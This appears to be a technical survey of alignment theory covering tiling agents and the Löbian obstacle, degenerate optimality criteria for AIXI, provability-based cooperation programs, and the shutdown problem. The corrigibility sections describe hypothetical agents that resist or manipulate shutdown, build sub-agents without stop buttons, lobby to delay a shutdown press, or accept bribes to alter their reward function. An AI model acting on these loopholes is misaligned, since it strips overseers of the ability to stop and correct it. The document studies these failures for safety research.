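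*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* keeps the theory but questions how researchers interpret it. Symbols have no meaning until someone connects them to the world, and an agent's reasoning is sound only relative to that connection. For example, a chess program whose model of the game omits castling may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still draw false conclusions about the game. No formal system can guarantee the connection by itself. The post concludes that every agent must believe that its own reasoning is sound, and that this belief is metalogical, meaning that it is about the agent's logic but is not an axiom of that logic. The belief covers any proof in the same logic, whoever finds it, so the agent can trust others' proofs as much as its own.

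A commenter asked what an agent with this belief would do differently. If the belief affects the agent's decisions, it works like an extra axiom that the agent's logic, L, is sound. The agent can then trust agents that use L alone, but not agents that share the extra belief, such as its own later self. If the belief doesn't affect how the agent reasons, the agent is the same as the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and their proofs still apply. The commenter compared the proposal to solving the problem by forgetting Löb's theorem.

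The post's author replied that a parent need not care what its successor believes, provided the successor produces only valid proofs in L. That is enough for a successor that only reports proofs, like Weaver's assistants. But a successor that builds its own successor also acts on its belief that L is sound, so the parent has to vouch for that belief too.

A more promising suggestion in the post is that an agent should be less than certain of soundness and revise that belief with experience. This really would change how the agent reasons, and researchers had already begun to explore such agents.

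### Replacing proof with expected value

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If □φ means "the agent is at least 90% sure of φ", the proof can fail at the step that derives □ψ from □(φ → ψ) and □φ. An agent that is 90% sure that φ implies ψ, and 90% sure of φ, may be only 80% sure of ψ.

As Demski and colleagues note, Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, they prove several such results, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

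In a comment under his call for collaborators, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He did not say which solutions looked suspicious, though T-n, with its false belief about set theory, is an obvious candidate. He also thinks that maximising expected value is a better model of an agent than proving each action safe. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system and then check what happens when the assumptions hold only approximately.

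In *Understanding Trust*, an agent receives an observation, which includes its memory, and chooses one of the actions available given that observation. Some actions are self-modifying: they change how the agent will respond to other observations. Each self-modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. An agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it does not prefer to modify the choice it makes at that other moment.

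This agent trusts its later self by default and interferes only if it expects to gain by doing so, whereas in the Löbian setting a parent could not build its successor without a proof.

The easiest result concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, and the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. Slepnev's agent is open to much the same complaint.

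UDT 1.0 evaluates its response to each observation separately, without knowing how it will respond to the others. This fits the Vingean principle better, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if the presses differ. It knows which press it is making, so the two observations differ. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it presses green the other time, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. It would press green only if it put that chance above one third.

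This agent has a good reason to modify itself, because it would be sure of $10 if it could press green and also fix its other choice as green. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such problems.

In their first theorem for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Tiling follows in a few lines, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". It amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what they wanted to explain.

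### The main theorem and its assumptions

Their main theorem says that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. To state the assumptions, let m be a self-modifying action available at observation o, and suppose that it forces the response c at another observation, o′. The best pair is the ordinary action for o and the response to o′ that together have the highest expected utility. All expectations come from the agent's prior, the beliefs it has before it observes anything. The theorem has five assumptions:

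1. Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: m has the same expected utility as its imitation would have if the agent were already going to respond to o′ with c.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent assumes only that its response to o′ will be the one in the best pair, without knowing which response that is. With the best ordinary action at o, it must then expect at least as much utility as the best pair gives. (An argmax is the option with the highest value.)
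4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response to o′ with the highest expected utility on its own is also the one in the best pair.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows the rule of UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions the rule will select.

The proof compares m with the best ordinary action at o:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as its imitation together with c.
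2. The imitation is an ordinary action, so this combination is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o, given that the response to o′ will be "the one in the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace that description with "the response that has the highest expected utility on its own".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose this response, so the condition adds no information. What remains is the expected utility of the best ordinary action.

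So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. Because the theorem allows ties, an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

Suppose a delivery robot will choose between two roads in the afternoon. The right-hand road has an expected utility of 60 and the left-hand road 40. In the morning, the robot can wait or lock in the right-hand road, with no penalty for either. By Fine-Grained Fairness, locking in that road is worth 60. If the robot has Faith in Joint Argmax, it values waiting and then taking "whichever road I rate higher" at 60 or more, even if it has not yet worked out which road that is. It therefore has no reason to lock in the right-hand road.

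Without that assumption, the robot might think it equally likely to take either road and value its afternoon decision at 50. Locking in the right-hand road would then look better by 10, and the theorem would fail. The robot could compare two roads in advance, but not a million routes. The assumption would still require it to value its unknown choice among the million at least as highly as the best route.

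### Whether the assumptions supply the trust

Demski and colleagues raise this worry themselves. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew that choice, or else overestimate it.

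They point out in defence that the agent only needs to know that its future actions follow the rule of UDT 1.0, not what those actions will be. The agent concludes that the actions are trustworthy by reasoning about the rule. This improves on their earlier theorem for UDT 1.0, where trust came directly from an assumption that the agent's decisions look good to it. The new assumption is still too strong, and they leave that problem to a better theory of agents with limited computing power.

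The defence is only partly convincing. An agent could learn its own decision procedure by reading its source code, and it could have reason to think that a particular problem needs no special coordination. The agent's faith is harder to justify. This faith plays a role similar to soundness in the Löbian setting, since it lets the agent infer "this will be as good as the best option" from "my procedure will select this". Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving its own soundness. The move to probability removes that barrier, but the paper then assumes the confidence that the barrier had ruled out, instead of deriving it.

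An agent that has already calculated all its expectations satisfies the assumption, because it knows which action "the best response" refers to and so values the description correctly. However, it has also predicted its own choice, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude. The paper gives no reason why an agent that has not done the calculation should have a high enough estimate.

Limited Self-Modification also leaves out much of the informal problem, which concerns successors that build further successors, because it allows no modification to install another self-modifying action. The setting cannot represent a faster search routine either, because it describes an agent only by its responses, not by how long they take. The theorem is therefore more informative about when an agent will leave itself unchanged than about when it can approve an improvement. Demski and colleagues acknowledge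 that the restriction is severe and expect to relax it. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, since no finite amount of experience can show all the effects of a permanent change.

These gaps do not make the theorem a degenerate solution, because nobody claims that it meets all the requirements. The proof shows exactly where it relies on confidence in later choices, which gives other researchers a specific assumption to weaken.

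### Agents that are still thinking

A realistic agent would also need a better way to handle its ignorance of mathematics. UDT relies on the agent's early beliefs, which may be poor. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it works out later whenever that benefits it.

They illustrate the aim with a variant of the bargain in which an agent pays $10 on tails so that a predictor will give it $100 on heads. In the variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some sample tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and refuse to pay if the probability of tails is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the sample and pay, as it would with a fair coin. UDT 1.1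 takes the sample into account exactly when the predictor does.

The authors want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they don't yet know what should count as an observation when the new information comes from thinking. The main proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues have a consistent framework for such self-referential probabilities, but no real computer could run it.

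### Learning how good one's choices will be

*Understanding Trust* does not explain where an agent's faith in its later choices would come from. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a manuscript that was online by June 2026, proposes that the agent could learn it. The manuscript is unsigned and shows no sign of peer review, so its longer proofs need independent checking. Its first result is that if Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε. This is easy to confirm from the proof above, because the error enters at step 3 and carries through unchanged. In the road example, the robot undervalues its later choice by 10, and locking in the right-hand road looks better by exactly 10.

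The manuscript then supposes that the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from its rewards. It uses a model of bounded rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023 to argue that the average error approaches zero. The agent can learn what a self-modification is worth without trying it because, by Fine-Grained Fairness, it can instead try the imitation together with the response that the self-modification would have forced.

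An agent's average error can approach zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that makes a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made only a thousand mistakes after a million rounds, and the proportion keeps falling. If one of those mistakes leads the agent to remove a safety property, better estimates later may not restore it.

One version of the result also requires the agent's choice at one observation to carry no information about its choice at the other. The manuscript shows why with a small example in which one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's choice at the other observation, and a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in both cases. But if the agent expects to make the worse choice at the other observation when it takes the first action, and the better choice when it takes the second, it compares 0.2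 with 0.8 and picks the second.

The manuscript offers two ways to drop this requirement. The agent can settle for stability in situations where its actual choice is best whatever it does at the other observation, even if it could do better elsewhere. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, in an ever smaller share of rounds. That commitment would be dangerous if some ordinary actions did irreversible damage, and it wouldn't help an agent that faces the decision only once.

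Both versions are still restricted to single changes and assume that the agent and its modified successor share the same beliefs. The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own beliefs, as a newly built agent would.

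## Degenerate solutions for optimality, cooperation and shutdown

Researchers working on problems other than tiling have also written requirements that a proposal can meet without solving the problem. Every agent meets one well-known definition of an optimal learner. In a game between programs that can read each other, a program can secure cooperation with a copy of itself just by checking that the other program's text matches its own. An AI system can obey every command to shut down by switching itself off as soon as it starts.

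### Optimality in an unknown environment

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as a model of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a positive weight, called its prior. It then acts to maximize the weighted average of future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a theoretical standard. The informal problem is to say in what sense such an agent does as well as possible.

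AIXI cannot be the best agent in every environment, since an agent designed for one environment will do better there. Hutter therefore used a weaker notion, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that policies like AIXI's have this property. These policies maximize a weighted average of performance across the environments, and a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average.

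In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can exclude bad policies. Suppose there are only two environments. In one, pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a green button gives 0. In the other, red gives 0.5 and green gives 0.4. Always pressing green is not Pareto optimal, because always pressing red does better in both.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the criterion excludes nothing in the class of all computable environments. Every policy is Pareto optimal there, even one that ignores its observations and repeats the same action forever. Their proof is by contradiction:

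1. Take any policy π. Suppose a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
2. The two policies must then act differently somewhere. So there is a finite history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions.
3. Construct an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. If the next action is the one π chooses, the environment pays 1 at every later step. After any other action it pays 0 forever.
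4. This environment is computable, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. That is true even if no program can calculate π as a whole.
5. In this environment π earns more than its rival, which contradicts step 1.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". Each rival policy needs its own buddy environment, because two policies may differ only in situations that a given environment never produces.

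For example, let π press red forever, and suppose AIXI presses red twice, receives no reward, and then tries green. The buddy environment gives no reward for the first two steps. If the agent presses red at the third step, it receives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, and if it presses green, it never receives any. With step weights of ½, ¼, ⅛, …, π's total is ¼ and AIXI's is 0, even though trying green after two unrewarded presses was sensible.

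The 2015 proof covers deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem for all policies. The proof uses only environments with finitely many states, so every policy also meets the criterion in many smaller classes of environments.

Hutter had described Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. A weak necessary condition can still be useful if it rules out some policies, but this one rules out none, so AIXI's meeting it is no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always presses red.

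### Attempts to repair the definition

Hutter's 2002 paper also defines a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, which uses the prior to weigh a policy's gains in some environments against its losses in others. A policy meets it if it has the highest weighted average reward. This does separate good scores from bad ones, but the scores depend on the weights. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, and a program's length depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine).

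Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With this prior, AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above a tiny threshold. It never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

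An obvious fix is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposed definition requires a short program that translates between the machine and a reference machine. But if the tiny reward in the example is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary one. Translating in the other direction requires a longer program for complicated policies, but doing nothing is a simple policy. The definition also replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

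Another proposal, weak asymptotic optimality, requires that the average amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible future reward from its current situation approach zero. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that achieves this in every computable environment, whichever machine the designer chooses, by adding exploration.

Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap. Suppose an agent jumps into a pit where every action gives a reward of 0. The best policy from inside the pit also gets 0, so the agent's shortfall is zero from then on. An agent that stays outside and gets 0.9 when it could get 0.95 has a larger shortfall. Lattimore's agent also takes exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion would be.

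### Cooperation by recognising a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who each know the other is rational should be able to cooperate. The informal problem is how reasoners can use what they know about each other to cooperate without becoming exploitable.

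In one formal version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz studied pairs of programs that form a program equilibrium, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) defines as a pair in which replacing either program would lower its expected payoff. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) also define a safe, or unexploitable, program as one that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

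A program called CliqueBot meets both conditions. It uses quining to get its own source code, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a program that is not a copy, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

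But CliqueBot does not reason about how its opponent will behave. If a programmer adds a harmless comment to one copy, the two programs no longer match, so both defect and get 1. Slepnev's agent A also relies on exact copies when it names its successors.

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer would have done all the reasoning in advance, and the program would still fail to recognise a suitable partner missing from the list. They wanted a program that works out for itself whether to cooperate.

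### FairBot's use of Löb's theorem

A program could try to predict its opponent by simulating it. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program finishes.

FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited. It is less obvious whether two FairBots would both cooperate because each proves that the other will, or both defect because neither finds a proof.

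Löb's theorem settles the question. Let F₁ and F₂ be FairBots, possibly with different source code. Let C₁ be the statement that F₁ cooperates with F₂, and C₂ the statement that F₂ cooperates with F₁.

1. PA can verify from the code that F₁ cooperates if PA proves C₂, and that F₂ cooperates if PA proves C₁. So PA proves □C₂ → C₁ and □C₁ → C₂.
2. If PA proves "C₁ and C₂", it also proves each part separately.
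3. PA therefore proves □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "C₁ and C₂".
5. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, so both cooperate.

Years before his agent A, Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. Löb's theorem is an obstacle in the tiling problem, but here it guarantees that the proof both programs need exists.

Barasz and colleagues also formally defined a property that FairBot has and CliqueBot lacks. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they act the same way as each other against every opponent. A program is behavioural if it responds in the same way to equivalent opponents, however they are written. Requiring this property excludes CliqueBot for a reason relevant to the informal problem, since the program must respond to what its opponent does.

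### PrudentBot and third parties

FairBot still cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues warn against thinking of every opponent as a person, though some people may see nothing wrong with FairBot's choice. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold stays at home to avoid infecting friends. The virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks the patient should repay it by going out.

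PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets it, but proving this requires the stronger theory. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. Con(PA) rules out this inconsistency, which PA alone cannot do. Once the second condition holds, an argument like the one for two FairBots shows that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots.

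With the payoffs above, each program in the left column gets:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Programs of this type need something like the check against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, whose choices depend only on whether certain statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. They prove that if a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once PA can prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

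Another program, JustBot, shows that unexploitability can also become an empty requirement if researchers test it only against modal agents. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, without checking how the opponent acts towards JustBot itself. JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent, so every modal agent acts the same way towards both, and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, which cooperates with it and gets 0.

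Optimality is as hard to define here as it is for AIXI. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X, which has the same role as a buddy environment. For any two modal agents that behave differently, there is a third that rewards the first and punishes the second. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough against opponents that might arise naturally, but they do not know how to formalise that judgement.

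*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes other programs that can cooperate without matching source code. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The others are a family of generalised PrudentBots that cooperate with each other even when their settings differ. All these results assume that each player can read the other's exact code, so Barasz and colleagues say they have not shown that intelligent agents in general will cooperate.

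### The shutdown problem

An AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually achieves more if it keeps running. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study a small version of the problem in which programmers have a shutdown button. The informal aim is a useful system that its programmers can still stop.

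In their model, the agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
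2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The fourth requirement resembles the tiling problem, since a safety property has to survive when the agent builds other agents.

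A useless agent can meet the first four requirements. Let the utility function U be 1 if the agent does nothing at first and then shuts down, and 0 otherwise. This agent shuts down whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to influence the programmers, and it never builds a successor. It fails only the fifth requirement, which Soares and colleagues included from the start.

Some later criteria are easier to satisfy. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected utility for humans is not negative. If shutting down has zero utility, an agent that immediately shuts itself down solves every such problem.

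*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that an agent seeking its own shutdown is "fairly safe" but not very useful. The paper's framework also covers agents that work for a while before shutting down. But its definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for some time, and even to improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

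*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems that seek shutdown, which others regard as a fault. The main difficulty with this proposal is the third requirement, because a system that wants to be shut down may manipulate people into doing it. Soares and colleagues worried that a system unable to reach its own button might behave destructively so that the programmers would press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that designers can overcome this problem.

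### Utility indifference

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. At a cost of 5 points' worth of work on the task, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

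| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them | Encourage them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The agent leaves the programmers alone only when the two rewards are close enough. A designer could set the shutdown reward to 100, but the right number changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that will neither cause nor prevent the use of a switch but will preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

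f(a) = (expected U_N if nobody presses the button, given a) − (expected U_S if somebody does, given a).

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if the button were not pressed and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so its expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed. Once the button is pressed, the correction is fixed, and the agent does best by maximising U_S and shutting down. In the example, leaving the programmers alone is worth 100 and influencing them in either direction is worth 95.

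This meets the first requirement. It also meets a formal version of the second and third, since the agent will not give up any expected U_N, calculated assuming nobody presses the button, to change the chance of a press. But it fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and its plan scores 99 if the machines obey the shutdown button and 100 if they don't. If the programmers press the button and the machines keep going, U_S may fall by a million, but the correction adds the million back. The agent therefore leaves the feature out for any gain in score, however small, no matter how much harm results.

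The formal version of the second and third requirements also has a loophole. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected U_N given no press is then 10, and the correction raises the agent's overall expected utility to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not affect the coin.

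The agent is now causing its own shutdown, which the third requirement forbids. By the same reasoning, it would remove a device that pressed the button when the coin landed heads, which would violate the second requirement. The proof that the agent won't make a sacrifice to influence the button is still correct, because the proof measures sacrifice by an expectation that the arm raises. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formal description of manipulation was neither necessary nor sufficient.

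They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from building the arm. The shutdown machinery was harder to deal with, because an agent that behaves exactly as U_N prescribes until somebody presses the button has no reason to use resources preparing for the press. The fourth and fifth requirements therefore conflict unless researchers specify how many resources the agent should use for this. An agent told to put preserving shutdown above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

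### Holtman's construction

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims that his agents meet all five requirements and also a sixth, which is to maintain the sensors and actuators they will need to shut down properly.

His correction is calculated at the moment the button is pressed. It gives the agent the value it could still have expected from then on if nobody had pressed the button, minus the value it expects under the shutdown goal. This removes the incentive to build the arm in the coin example. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has landed tails, and without the press the agent could have expected only 0 from then on. The correction brings its total to 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

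Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby the public. A petrol car earns 2 points before the public presses a button and loses 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after the sixth step. An agent with no correction lobbies for delay, and if it has enough influence, the public never presses the button. With the correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars, however much influence it has.

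Holtman attributes the earlier failure to meet the fourth requirement partly to the model that Soares and colleagues used. In that model, the agent's utility function was outside the simulated world, where nothing could damage it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world, which gives the agent a reason to protect it and to avoid creating a successor with different goals.

That leaves open what happens with sub-agents that have narrower jobs. In one simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent that either accepts a stop signal or does not. Both versions cost the same, and the corrected agent has no preference between them. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The agent then chooses the line whose sub-agent accepts the stop signal.

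The penalty does not cover a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. Holtman suggests several remedies for such cases. For the rest of the paper, he assumes that an advanced agent would usually want to keep control of its sub-agents anyway, and that this is enough to meet the fourth requirement. The simulations support part of this claim, but he assumes rather than proves that the requirement is met for sub-agents in general.

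The penalty also affects the fifth requirement, because it changes what the agent maximises. Holtman proves that before the press his agent acts exactly like one that maximises the normal reward function with the penalty included. Including the penalty is still a sensible way to reduce the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements.

| Requirement | Agent that switches itself off | Utility indifference | Holtman's agent |
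|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when the button is pressed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Do not prevent a press | Yes | No, it may remove a device that responds to good news | Yes, if disabling the button costs enough |
| 3. Do not cause a press | Yes | No, it may press the button after bad news | Yes, if pressing the button costs enough |
| 4. Build only agents that obey shutdown | Yes, it builds none | No | Assumed for sub-agents in general |
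| 5. Otherwise maximise U_N | No | Yes, in one interpretation | Yes, after adding a penalty to U_N |

Holtman's proofs also place conditions on the world, one of which is that the agent never finds it best to alter its own reward function. In a simulation where this condition fails, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction from its reward function. The agent accepts a bribe of six cars and starts lobbying. With a heavy penalty for changing its reward function, it refuses bribes of up to 5,000 cars. But an even heavier penalty could lead it to spend huge sums protecting itself from meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with its goals.

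### The dispute over what Holtman solved

Holtman says the construction resolves the failure that Soares and colleagues identified. He also thinks many of the open problems are much more tractable than Yudkowsky believes.

Other researchers have not treated the matter as settled. *Human Control* classes Holtman's later work as an indifference method and says that utility indifference does not fully incentivize an agent to be corrigible. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* still described corrigibility as an open problem in 2024.

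Holtman provides some of the strongest evidence that an agent can meet the formal requirements without fully solving the informal problem. In a revised version of the 2019 paper, he mentions follow-up work that describes an agent less corrigible than people would ideally like, although it provably meets all five original requirements and his sixth. Slepnev also found such a case for his own criteria.

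*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the design so that people can upload a new reward function at any time. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current function will never change. The paper presents the mechanism as one safety layer among several and lists remaining dangers. The agent might take the stop button apart for spare parts, build sub-agents without one, or scrap machinery that its current goals do not require. It might also fail to protect the button from an attacker.

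Acting as if the current goal will never change can also be wasteful. In the car factory, the agent may stop production just before the press to install equipment for petrol cars that it will never use. This maximises the normal reward function, as the fifth requirement demands, but a factory owner who expected the press would not buy the equipment.

The construction is therefore a substantial advance on the formal problem, because it removes the coin loophole and provably has several properties under stated conditions. It does not completely solve even the formal problem, because the general case of the fourth requirement depends on an assumption.

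### Usefulness and the cost of safety

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley describes the task as designing a useful agent that will leave the shutdown button working and under human control. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, divides Thornley's version into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version leaves out successors but still excludes an agent that switches itself off.

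The clause also makes the problem hard. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, the agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. A competent agent usually has one of these preferences, because it can accomplish more by continuing to run.

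Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a longer future and a shorter one, but it is not exactly indifferent between them either. It can still prefer doing a task well to doing it badly over the same period.

Thorstad challenges one of the six assumptions, that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button as long as the results are the same. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked. He also rejects the rule against causing shutdown requests, since it could be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

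He also complains that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform worse. Requiring an agent to act "competently" rules out one that does nothing, but it doesn't limit how much performance a designer may give up. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that works at half its ability counts as a success or a degenerate solution.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explicitly puts safety ahead of performance. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person. It also requires the system to pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of completed work could compensate for blocking a shutdown.

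*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins by proving that no single reward function can meet all five of the original requirements across a class of environments with three features. One action switches the agent off and gives it zero reward from then on. Another action replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The environments also contain catastrophic states that people regard as bad but the agent's reward function scores as good.

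This need not contradict Holtman's result. An agent that judges outcomes by the rewards it actually receives has a reason to replace them with the larger constant. Holtman's agent judges future events by its present reward function, so it does not have the same reason to do this. His proofs also assume that the agent will not change that function.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds to the impossibility by separating safety from task performance and proving that the safety terms take priority, even if the agent's estimates contain some error. It also shows that no general method can check whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after being tampered with, though a check is possible over a limited number of steps.

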